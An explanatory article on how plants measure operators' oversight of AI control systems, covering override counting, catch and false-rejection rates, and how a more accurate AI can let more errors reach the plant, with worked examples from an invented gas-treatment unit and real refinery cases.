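# Measuring how operators oversee AI in industrial control: overrides, response times and reliance

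## How operators supervise AI in a control room

Refineries, gas plants and power grids have run under automatic control for decades, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work. The AI recommends a change to the process or makes the change itself, and a human operator in the control room remains responsible for stopping it when it is wrong. "Operator" here means the person at the desk, not the company that owns the plant. A company can measure whether operators stop the AI's wrong actions by counting how often they overrule it, timing how quickly they act when the process goes wrong, and checking whether they follow the AI when it is wrong or refuse it when it is right. Interpreting these measurements takes some knowledge of what an operator can see and do.

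### The plant and its controls

The running example is an invented gas-treatment unit. Raw natural gas contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The gas rises through a tall column while a solution of amines, chemicals that bind both substances, trickles down through it. The solution then flows to a second column, where steam heats it until it releases them, and pumps send it back to the first. Steam is expensive, but with too little of it the solution returns still carrying some of both, and hydrogen sulphide stays in the treated gas.

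Sensors measure flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. A controller compares one of these measurements, such as the steam flow, with a target value, called the set point, and moves a valve to bring the measurement to that target. The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) calls this a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the input. A large plant has many such loops. A distributed control system, or DCS, connects them and shows them on screens, where the operator can change a set point, move a valve directly or put a loop into manual mode, in which people control the system completely.

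An alarm alerts the operator when a measurement leaves its normal range. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A separate protection system backs up the alarms. HSE's *Control systems* describes its two main parts, trips and interlocks. Trips detect that the plant has passed a safe limit and bring it back to a safe state, often by shutting it down, while interlocks block actions that could start a hazard. Both should be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a single fault does not disable control and protection together.

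The operator's vigilance still matters when trips are in place, because a controller that misbehaves places more demands on them, and HSE points out that every extra demand raises the overall chance that protection fails. Safety engineers do not treat the operator as a dependable barrier either. Where safety requires an operator to act, HSE typically assumes a failure one time in ten, even in a well designed system, and one in a hundred at best. Those planning figures are for operators in general and predate AI agents, meaning software that uses a learned model to propose or carry out control actions.

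### Where the AI sits

Engineers locate plant software by its level in the Purdue Model, a layered map of industrial networks. Sensors and valves are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the DCS and the operator's screens at level 2, site-wide systems such as data archives at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in six other countries, uses this map to show where AI is used, with predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. Some level 1 controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help hold a known safe state. Predictive models at higher levels look for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance or give operators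 recommendations.

Most of these uses only inform people, but an AI agent that runs a distillation column controls equipment and doesn't fit neatly at one level of the map. According to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), the control AI of the Japanese automation company Yokogawa runs on its own station at level 2.5 or 3 and connects to the DCS. The software therefore moves valves at level 0 even though it sits well above the local controllers.

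CISA distinguishes passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which influences control directly. The agencies warn that with active AI, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

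### Three ways to share the work

What an operator can do depends on who has to act for a change to go ahead. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a general framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A coarser division into advice, veto and autonomous control is enough for measuring oversight.

Under advice, the AI proposes changes and the operator decides whether to make them. For example, the screen might show a proposal to cut the steam set point from 20.0 to 19.2 tonnes an hour, but the set point doesn't change until the operator enters the new value. A wrong proposal can therefore do harm only if the operator acts on it. An operator overrides the AI by rejecting its proposal or entering a different value. If nobody responds to a proposal, it lapses, and the plant has to decide in advance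 whether to count that as a rejection. Intervention is a broader term for any action an operator takes to change the course of the process when something is going wrong, whether or not the AI has proposed anything. Under advice, operators intervene as they did before the AI was introduced, by moving a set point or a valve.

Under veto, the same proposal appears with a countdown of perhaps two minutes and takes effect when the countdown ends unless the operator blocks or edits it. Blocking or editing counts as an override. An operator who intervenes may also have to suspend the AI, because its next proposal could otherwise undo the correction. Attention is hard to measure under veto because an operator who agrees with a proposal and one who is not looking leave the same record.

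Under autonomous control, the AI changes the process directly instead of proposing changes first. The operator watches and can override a change only after the AI has made it, for example by putting the steam back to 20.0. Intervening often means switching the AI off, but *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes gentler options: pausing the AI until a situation has passed, taking over fine control for a while, or temporarily changing a threshold that the AI works to. Unlike an emergency stop, these all let the AI resume afterwards.

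Vendors tend to sort the same systems by what the AI outputs. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi distinguished AI that suggests set points to people, AI that enters set points itself and AI that decides the valve position directly. The difference between the last two matters to the person watching because an AI that enters set points leaves a conventional controller underneath, still holding the steam flow at the set point it receives, whereas an AI that moves the valve replaces that controller. Kanokogi added that staff must still monitor the plant from the control room, as they do with conventional control.

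### AI on live processes

The best-documented case of autonomous control is a purification tower for butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional controllers could not keep the tower's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, describes the handover to AI. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS by hand. The AI took direct control only after this period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks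 active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control at any time. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has been in service for more than four years.

The count of zero takeovers in 35 days does not capture operators' doubts about the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. The calls suggest that some operators wanted permission before using a stop button they were already allowed to use.

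The closest real counterpart to the invented unit is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where, according to Yokogawa (2025), several coordinated AI agents now control acid gas removal. The company introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that they could use the plant's safety functions. It reports initial results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention". That decrease may well be a benefit, as Yokogawa presents it, but interventions would fall whether the process had become steadier or operators had stopped checking. The announcement doesn't describe how operators can step in or how often they had reason to.

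ENEOS (2024) reports that an AI system has run a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2024. The unit has as many as 930 sensors, and the system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. ENEOS does not describe how operators can step in. They probably could not check 13 simultaneous valve movements one by one, so they presumably supervise the system by judging the unit's overall behaviour.

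These plants are ahead of most. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, a 2026 survey of the field, quotes a software executive who calls the present state "supervised autonomy", roughly an autopilot with a person paying attention. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa engineer says plants can use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for recommendations but not yet for closed-loop control.

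### Overrides, bypasses and misplaced reliance

From here on, an override means an operator's rejection, change or reversal of a specific AI recommendation or action. In Herrmann's example, an AI warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much, and the plant operator deliberately ignores the warning. She has a spare pump ready and wants to find out whether the prediction is right, so her override is neither careless nor hostile to the AI.

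Plants often also use "override" for deliberately disabling an alarm or protective function, which is a bypass. For example, a crew that disables the high-level trip on a column while a technician calibrates its sensor has bypassed the trip, even if no AI is involved. Counting bypasses together with overrides of AI would make both numbers meaningless.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Suppose the hydrogen sulphide analyser on the gas-treatment unit sticks at a low reading, and the AI uses that reading to propose less steam. An operator who accepts the proposal despite having a laboratory result that contradicts the analyser has over-relied on the AI.

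Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which operators reject or ignore the AI when it is right. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gives an example from conventional automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She mentions no fault in the automatic controls and attributes the habit to the value people place on their own skill.

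Researchers such as Herrmann also speak of over-trust and under-trust. Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask operators about it, whereas reliance is behavior that a control system can record.

### What automation leaves to people

In an argument that still frames this subject, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, said that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes abnormal situations that nobody could specify in advance, but the operator has lost the routine work that used to provide practice. Control skill fades without use, and an unpractised operator can set a process swinging around a target that a practised one would reach in a few smooth moves. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants used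 to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for its effects until they are beyond control. The operator must also judge whether the automation is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

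Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and cases she knew, and reports no experiment. Its argument still applies directly to AI, as the Yokkaichi tower shows. Operators there no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes, so they lose 96 rounds of practice a day. Bainbridge also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow. Staff at Yokkaichi say their AI sometimes makes valve moves that humans would never think of. They see this as a chance to learn, and it may be, but it also makes it harder for operators to tell whether a strange move is clever or a mistake.

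### The log entry

In the invented gas-treatment unit, the AI advises operators by proposing 1,000 set-point changes a month. Of these, 980 are right and 20 are wrong, where "wrong" means that a later engineering review would conclude that the plant should not make the change. Four crews share the work equally, so each sees about 250 proposals a month, of which an average of five are wrong.

To measure anything about how the crews handle them, the plant needs one record per proposal. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, under an identity distinct from that of any human user. The operator's half of the exchange has to go into the same record. For the stuck analyser, with a crew that notices, an entry might look like this:

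| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Proposal shown at 03:12:05, answered at 03:14:40 |
| Plant state | Steam 20.0 tonnes an hour; hydrogen sulphide 2.1 parts per million, unchanged since midnight |
| AI proposal and confidence | Cut steam set point to 19.2; confidence 91% |
| What the screen displayed | Proposal, expected saving and a two-hour trend, but not the confidence |
| Operator action | Rejected |
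| Stated reason | "Analyser looks stuck, 02:30 lab sample was 3.8" |
| Outcome | Technician found a blocked sample line; review judged the proposal wrong |

The display field is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell later whether an operator disregarded a warning or never had one on the screen. The outcome takes the most work to record. Engineers can observe some of the effects of an accepted proposal, but a rejected one never runs, so an engineer has to work out afterwards what it would have done, preferably without knowing the operator's decision.

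## How this differs from monitoring equipment and model accuracy

Plants that run AI usually already do system-health monitoring, in which technicians check that sensors, networks, servers and software are running. They usually also do model-performance monitoring, in which engineers check that the AI's outputs are accurate and stay accurate. Interface monitoring is a third kind, the continuing measurement of how operators and the AI interact.

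The stuck hydrogen sulphide analyser shows why a plant needs all three. It keeps sending a valid signal, so the system-health display shows a working instrument unless someone has set up a check for readings that never change. Engineers can count the AI's proposal to cut steam as an error only after a laboratory result or a review proves it wrong, and that count doesn't measure how the crew responded. The operator's action at 03:14 determines whether the gas leaves the plant with too much hydrogen sulphide in it.

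Interface monitoring uses several rates. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI decisions operators had a real chance to override. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that operators stop or correct, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct AI decisions they override.

| | System-health monitoring | Model-performance monitoring | Interface monitoring |
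|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the equipment running? | Are the AI's outputs accurate, and do they stay accurate? | Do operators stop the AI when it is wrong and let it work when it is right? |
| Data | Sensor status, network delays, server load, software faults | AI inputs and outputs, laboratory results, engineering reviews | Proposals, screen contents, operator actions and their timing, engineering reviews |
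| Usual readers | Maintenance and IT staff | AI engineers and the vendor | Operations managers, safety engineers, trainers |
| Needs the correct answer? | No | Yes for accuracy, no for spotting a change in the inputs | No for the override rate, yes for the catch rate and false-rejection rate |
| Failure it misses | Working equipment that produces a wrong proposal | An operator who accepts a wrong proposal | A fault that has not yet affected any decision |

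Measuring model accuracy requires correct answers, which are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once an AI system is in use, according to a paper quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Interface monitoring avoids part of this problem because a plant can compute an override rate from the log the same day. But an override rate alone is ambiguous, and measuring the catch rate requires the same reviews as measuring model accuracy.

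The readers differ because they can change different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people review many outputs together and then retrain the AI or change the task, the staffing or the organisation. It also adds a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. The operator at the desk works in real time. Interface data are mostly useful for systemic oversight, because a manager can't tell from one accepted proposal that a crew has stopped checking, but might be able to from three months of them.

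### Why a more accurate AI can let more errors through

Model accuracy describes what the AI proposes. What happens to the plant depends on the proposals that survive the operator:

wrong actions reaching the plant = AI errors × (1 − catch rate)

In the gas-treatment unit, the AI makes 20 wrong proposals in every 1,000. Suppose the operators catch 90% of them. The vendor then supplies a better model that makes 10 wrong proposals in every 1,000. Over the following months, the operators seldom see a mistake, and the share they catch falls to 60%.

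| Per 1,000 decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy on the dashboard | 98% | 99% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 60% |
| Errors that operators stop | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong actions reaching the plant | 2 | 4 |

The accuracy dashboard improves while the number of wrong actions doubles. A system-health display would show nothing unusual in either period.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) express the same relation in probabilities in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI errs with probability p and the person detects and corrects an error with probability q, the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q). That gives 99.8% with the old model and 99.6% with the new one. Neither figure looks alarming, so it helps to report the number of wrong actions beside the percentage.

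The catch rate can fall without leaving the plant worse off. If the AI makes half as many errors, the operators' miss rate can double, from 10% to 20%, without more wrong actions getting through. At a catch rate of 85%, 1.5 wrong actions per 1,000 would get through with the new model, which is fewer than before even though the operators have become less careful. In the example, the miss rate quadrupled, so more wrong actions got through.

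Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort between checking each job and taking on more jobs. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI improves the joint result, even though the worker spends less effort on each job. If the worker overestimates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. If the worker underestimates the AI, the joint result still improves, but more slowly. The paper reports no experiment, and a control-room operator can't always trade checking for extra output. Still, the risk it describes also matters in a control room, where a crew's attention could fall faster than the AI's error rate.

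The number of errors also depends on how many proposals the AI makes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because of AI-assisted development, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, if the better AI in the gas unit also made 3,000 proposals a month instead of 1,000, it would make 30 errors a month instead of 20, and operators would have three times as many proposals to check. You could not see either increase from a rate per 1,000 decisions.

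### What the formula leaves out

The formula is exact when the catch rate is measured on the same errors it is applied to. If a plant measures the rate on one kind of error and applies it to another, the result is a guess. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that the gain from pairing a person with an AI depends on how weakly their errors are correlated. An operator who judges a steam proposal using the same analyser as the AI will miss most of the errors that analyser causes, however good the operator is at catching other mistakes. Retraining may also remove the obvious errors first and leave the ones people find hard to spot, so the catch rate would fall even if operators were as attentive as ever.

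The formula also omits correct proposals that operators reject, so a crew that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% but get no use from the AI. It doesn't weigh errors by their consequences either, so a slightly wasteful steam setting counts as much as one that lets poisonous gas through. Under autonomous control, it is more useful to count the wrong actions that operators fail to correct before harm occurs.

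Accuracy scores also miss the harm that wrong advice does to a person's own judgement. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, describes cases in which people start with the right answer, see incorrect AI advice and switch to the wrong one. A standard accuracy score treats the AI's output as independent of the human, so it counts these cases the same as ones in which the person noticed the mistake and recovered. Lee argues that evaluators should measure such effects from records of what people accepted, changed and overrode, because the trust people report in surveys is a poor guide to what they do.

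### Does the catch rate really fall?

The drop from 90% to 60% is invented, but its direction has some support, mostly from outside control rooms. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that developed a questionnaire on the subject, cites an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

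People may miss targets simply because the targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare than when they were common. In one of the two experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in that condition, so having a second person check at the desk might not help much either. These results apply only loosely to the gas unit, where wrong proposals fall from 2% to 1%. Both rates are low, and an experiment that compares 10% with 90% can't show how much that halving would matter.

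Incentives could also reduce checking as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues prove that if a company pays people only for the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rare, because someone who accepts every output already gets nearly all of them right. Under simple schemes that pay a fixed amount per correct output, the minimum pay is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the pay. The proof assumes people care only about pay and the effort of checking, which is a poor description of an operator who works a few hundred metres from the gas. But the result suggests that a crew bonus tied to product quality would do little to keep operators checking an accurate AI.

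None of this provides a number that a plant could use as its own. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers AI agents in businesses, calls for the success rate of human review to be measured or stated openly as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By the paper's standard, a safety case for the gas unit that assumed a 90% catch rate because an operator is present would need to support that figure with measurements or state openly that it is an assumption.

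### Human factors in NIST's categories

Interface monitoring has a place in the most systematic recent survey of the field, though an awkward one. Rao and colleagues wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for NIST, which released it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
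- operational: does its infrastructure provide consistent service?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact?
- security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow laws, standards and other rules?
- large-scale impacts: what are its wider effects on people?

Model-performance monitoring corresponds roughly to functionality, system-health monitoring to operational, and interface monitoring to human factors.

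Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and then tested them in three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops involved 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium, respectively. The literature review eventually grew to 87 papers. The categories describe what practitioners and researchers talk about, not what a plant should do. They focus on generative AI, although the team considers the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

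They find human factors relatively underexplored. The evidence is indirect. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and produced a wider range of challenges than the other categories. This could mean that researchers neglect a subject practitioners worry about, or it could reflect who came to the workshops. They also find that organisations underuse telemetry, the data that systems collect automatically as people use them. This finding is based on a single quoted comment from a participant who wanted more thought about what such data reveal about usage. A control system that timestamps every set-point change already collects plenty of telemetry. Telemetry also avoids a problem that participants raised about pop-up surveys, which most people ignore and which mainly unhappy users answer.

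Rao and colleagues define human-factors monitoring as measuring "human-system interactions", for purposes such as high-quality outputs and transparency, which are both properties of the AI. A company could meet that definition by checking that its AI gives clear explanations, without ever checking whether operators catch its mistakes. The category could include that second check, since one illustrative comment mentions "joint human-AI performance" and another is about how users change their behaviour as they work with AI. But none of the six challenges listed under human factors mentions over-reliance or missed errors.

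### What CISA asks plants to monitor

The guidance that CISA and its partners wrote for industrial plants lists "AI dependency" as a risk. Operators may miss critical safety information because the AI missed it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. To address this risk through education, CISA advises plants to train staff in AI fundamentals, have them check the AI against other sensors or their own senses, and write clear procedures for interventions.

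CISA prescribes monitoring for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. Besides logs of AI inputs and outputs, it asks plants for performance dashboards, anomaly detection and indicators of "AI effectiveness". Plants should also decide in advance when to fall back to conventional control, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. All of these measures track the AI. In a fictional example about generator maintenance, the measures of success are less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better equipment effectiveness.

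The guidance does not recommend measuring how often operators override the AI, how fast they respond or whether they follow it when it is wrong. It lists "user behavior analytics" among the ways to protect sensitive data, so the term concerns improper access, and it uses "behavioral analytics" to refer to the behaviour of devices. CISA recommends regular review meetings that include operators, and a plant could read "AI effectiveness" broadly enough to cover the catch rate. The guidance counts the detection of AI errors among the benefits of human oversight, but does not recommend checking whether operators detect them. Training records can show that every operator attended a course on over-reliance, but not whether they reject bad proposals.

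Measuring people in control rooms has precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews twelve elements of a nuclear plant's human-factors programme, including "human performance monitoring", which is separate from training and from the design of the screens.

### One event, two analyses

The three kinds of monitoring can overlap, and Rao and colleagues concede that their own categories do. Overrides are a useful sign of model drift, because operators who suddenly start rejecting proposals may have noticed that the AI has become worse. In a medical example, Gaube and colleagues say that clusters of overrides by clinicians may indicate drift or unsuitable data, but may equally indicate misuse of the interface, heavy workload or poor training.

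The data overlap, so a plant should collect them once, but the analyses use different denominators. The engineer responsible for the AI counts the rejected proposal at 03:12 as one of 20 errors in 1,000 proposals and looks for others with the same cause. The person studying oversight counts it as one of the 18 errors the crew caught out of 20, with a response time of 2 minutes 35 seconds. If the crew had accepted the proposal, the engineer's error count would be the same but the catch rate would be lower. The blocked sample line is also reported to the maintenance team, so this event is used in all three kinds of monitoring.

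A hospital case shows how running only one of these analyses could mislead. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, where staff overrode most of them. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. A second group interviewed staff and managers. Around that time the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses, many of them new, who saw the task as the job of infection-control staff. Anyone who treated the rise as purely a technical fault would have searched the software for a problem that lay in policy and staffing. The alerts came from a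 records system, not an AI agent, but the difficulty would be the same in a plant.

Using overrides to measure AI error is even riskier, because the AI appears to improve when operators check its proposals less. Engineers may do it anyway because reviews are slow and the override log is already available. In the earlier example, operators stopped 18 wrong proposals per 1,000 with the old model and 6 with the new one. If they rejected no correct proposals, an engineer who counted overrides as errors would report that the AI's errors had fallen by two-thirds. In fact, errors had fallen by half, and the number of wrong actions reaching the plant had doubled.

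The remedy is to keep the two measurements independent and then compare them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This comparison requires the plant to find the AI's errors without relying on operators' objections, by reviewing accepted proposals as well as rejected ones. Such a review takes a lot of work and finds few errors, since with the new model a random sample of 100 accepted proposals would contain an average of 0.4 wrong ones.

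## Override frequency

Most plants could count overrides from records they already keep. Control systems log operators' manual actions, but plants rarely analyse those logs, according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of whether such data can predict how well operators respond to alarms. To calculate an override rate, a plant first has to decide which actions count as overrides and what to divide the count by, and either decision can change the result considerably.

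### Counting rules

A proposal that the operator rejects outright counts as one override. One that lapses unanswered should be counted separately, because the operator may have disagreed with it, been busy or never seen it.

Partial changes need a measure of size. A simple one compares the operator's departure from the proposal with the change that the AI proposed:

size of override = |operator's value − AI's value| ÷ |AI's value − current value|

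Suppose the AI proposes to cut the steam set point in the gas-treatment unit from 20.0 to 19.2 tonnes an hour, and the operator enters 19.6. The size of the override is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%. Leaving the steam at 20.0 gives 100%, and raising it to 20.4 gives 150%. Entering 19.25 gives 6%, which is probably rounding rather than disagreement, so the plant needs a threshold below which it treats the proposal as accepted. A threshold of 10% would work here, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the results.

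Under autonomous control, an override is an operator action that reverses the AI's, and ordinary logs don't distinguish it from other operator actions. If the AI cuts the steam at 14:00, an operator who restores it at 14:10 is overriding the AI, but one who raises it at 18:00 because more gas is arriving is operating the plant normally. Counting only reversals made within a set time, such as thirty minutes, separates most of these cases, but it misses an operator who leaves the steam alone and compensates by increasing the amine flow.

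Switching the AI off is harder to count because one action rejects an unknown number of decisions. The gas-treatment unit gets about 33 proposals a day, so if operators switch the AI off for three days of a 30-day month, about 100 proposals never appear. Suppose they override 18 of the other 900. The override rate is 2.0% if the plant ignores the switch-off, 2.1% if it counts the switch-off as one override, and 11.8% if it counts every missing proposal as a rejection. The 2.0% figure includes only decisions that operators had a real chance to override, but it leaves out the most drastic thing they did that month, so the plant should report the number and length of switch-offs next to it.

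Some interfaces don't make a single recommendation that operators can override. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage power grid. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, which in their view reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Choosing the third option on the list is therefore not an override. The company could count how often operators reject every option, but that figure wouldn't be comparable with the override rate of a tool that makes single proposals.

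### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the gas-treatment unit runs under veto for a month, and operators block 20 of 1,000 proposals. For 200 of the proposals, the countdown ran out while the operator was dealing with an urgent alarm elsewhere. The same 20 overrides then give three different rates:

| Divide 20 overrides by | Result | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 proposals | 2.0% | How many proposals nobody was free to check |
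| The 800 that operators had a real chance to block | 2.5% | How the plant defines a real chance |
| 60 twelve-hour shifts | 0.33 per shift | How many proposals the AI makes |

The 800 proposals that operators had a real chance to override are the best denominator for judging operators, but counting them takes the most work. The plant has to define a real chance, for example as a proposal that stayed on the screen for at least a minute with no high-priority alarm active. It should also report the 200 proposals it excluded, because they took effect without anyone checking them, which may worry a manager more than the override rate.

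An override rate that combines different kinds of decision can also change when only the mix of decisions changes. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software under a user's supervision, asks for permission before individual commands and sometimes presents a whole plan for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of the permission requests but 39% of the plans. With 100 permission requests for every 5 plans, the combined rejection rate would be 4.7%. If the tool presented fewer plans, that rate would fall even if users were just as careful. A gas plant has the same problem if it counts small steam adjustments together with changes to the start-up sequence.

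An override rate gives every proposal the same weight, so the record also needs to show how serious the consequences of each decision could be. Engineers can assign each type of decision a worst credible outcome in advance, so that nobody has to judge severity during a shift.

An accident at an air separation plant, which splits air into its component gases, shows what a count of overrides alone would miss. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes how the algorithm that controlled changes in the plant's load received incorrect feedback and took the wrong action. The operators on duty didn't understand its abnormal behaviour at first. They eventually switched it off, but their manual control was so slow that a key safety indicator fell below its second limit and the accident got worse. An override log would record this as one override of a wrong action, making it look as if oversight had worked.

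### One rate, three unknowns

Even a carefully counted override rate has a more basic problem. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. Out of N decisions, e × N are wrong, and operators override a share c of them. The other (1 − e) × N are right, and operators override a share f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

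The plant observes only the left-hand side. Consider two alternative months in the gas-treatment unit, one with crew A at the desk for all 1,000 proposals and one with crew B:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 2 of 980 | 15 of 980 |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 25% |
| False-rejection rate | 0.2% | 1.5% |
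| Wrong actions reaching the plant | 2 | 15 |

Under crew B, more than seven times as many errors get through, and most of the overrides are mistakes. A manager who sees only the 2.0% override rate can't distinguish the two months. Knowing the AI's error rate doesn't help, since it is 2% in both. If the error rate is unknown, the same override rate could also come from an AI that makes 40 wrong proposals and a crew that stops 16 of them and rejects 4 correct ones. In that case 24 errors get through, more than in either month.

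An override rate equal to the AI's error rate does not show that operators are catching its errors. Perfect operators would produce that rate, but Crew B comes close to it while objecting mostly to correct proposals.

The override rate limits how many of the AI's errors operators can have caught and how many of its correct proposals they can have rejected. Each caught error requires an override, so the share of errors caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and operators override 0.5% of its proposals, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. If they override 2% of 1,000 proposals, 980 of which are correct, they reject at most 20 correct ones. A low override rate therefore rules out widespread under-reliance but not over-reliance, which is usually the more dangerous failure.

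Override frequency becomes an even poorer measure of whether operators catch errors as the AI improves. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 proposals in a month, only one of them wrong, and operators reject 2% of the correct ones, or about 20. The total is 20 overrides if they miss the error and 21 if they catch it. A manager would be unlikely to notice that difference, although the catch rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

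### What plants already count

Long before plants had AI agents, they measured how much people let automation do, and their oldest measure is the share of control loops that operators keep in manual. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, from around 2000, reported on 26,000 PID controllers, the standard type that holds one measurement at its set point. It classed 36% as "open loop", meaning they were in manual, or their output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the sampled time. Another 32% performed poorly or only fairly, and about a third worked acceptably.

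The 36% does not measure operators' distrust, because some of those controllers were in their normal state, such as one that a plant uses only during start-up. Others were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of a problem with the process. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller say operators had removed automatic control from almost 30% of sampled controllers. An earlier survey had also found 30% in manual. According to ISA, the automation engineers' society, a 2001 British report identified those loops as a primary source of operating losses.

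For a single controller, engineers compute a service factor, the fraction of time the controller is in use. In the spreadsheet method described by AIChE (2020), the American chemical engineers' institute, an engineer exports a week of one-minute data, scores each minute 1 if the controller was working and 0 if it was in manual or had no effect, and averages the scores. AIChE calls anything under 50% poor and anything over 90% good. The "no effect" check is needed because a controller can be in automatic while the controller below it isn't using its output. An AI agent could likewise appear as "on" while the DCS isn't accepting its set points.

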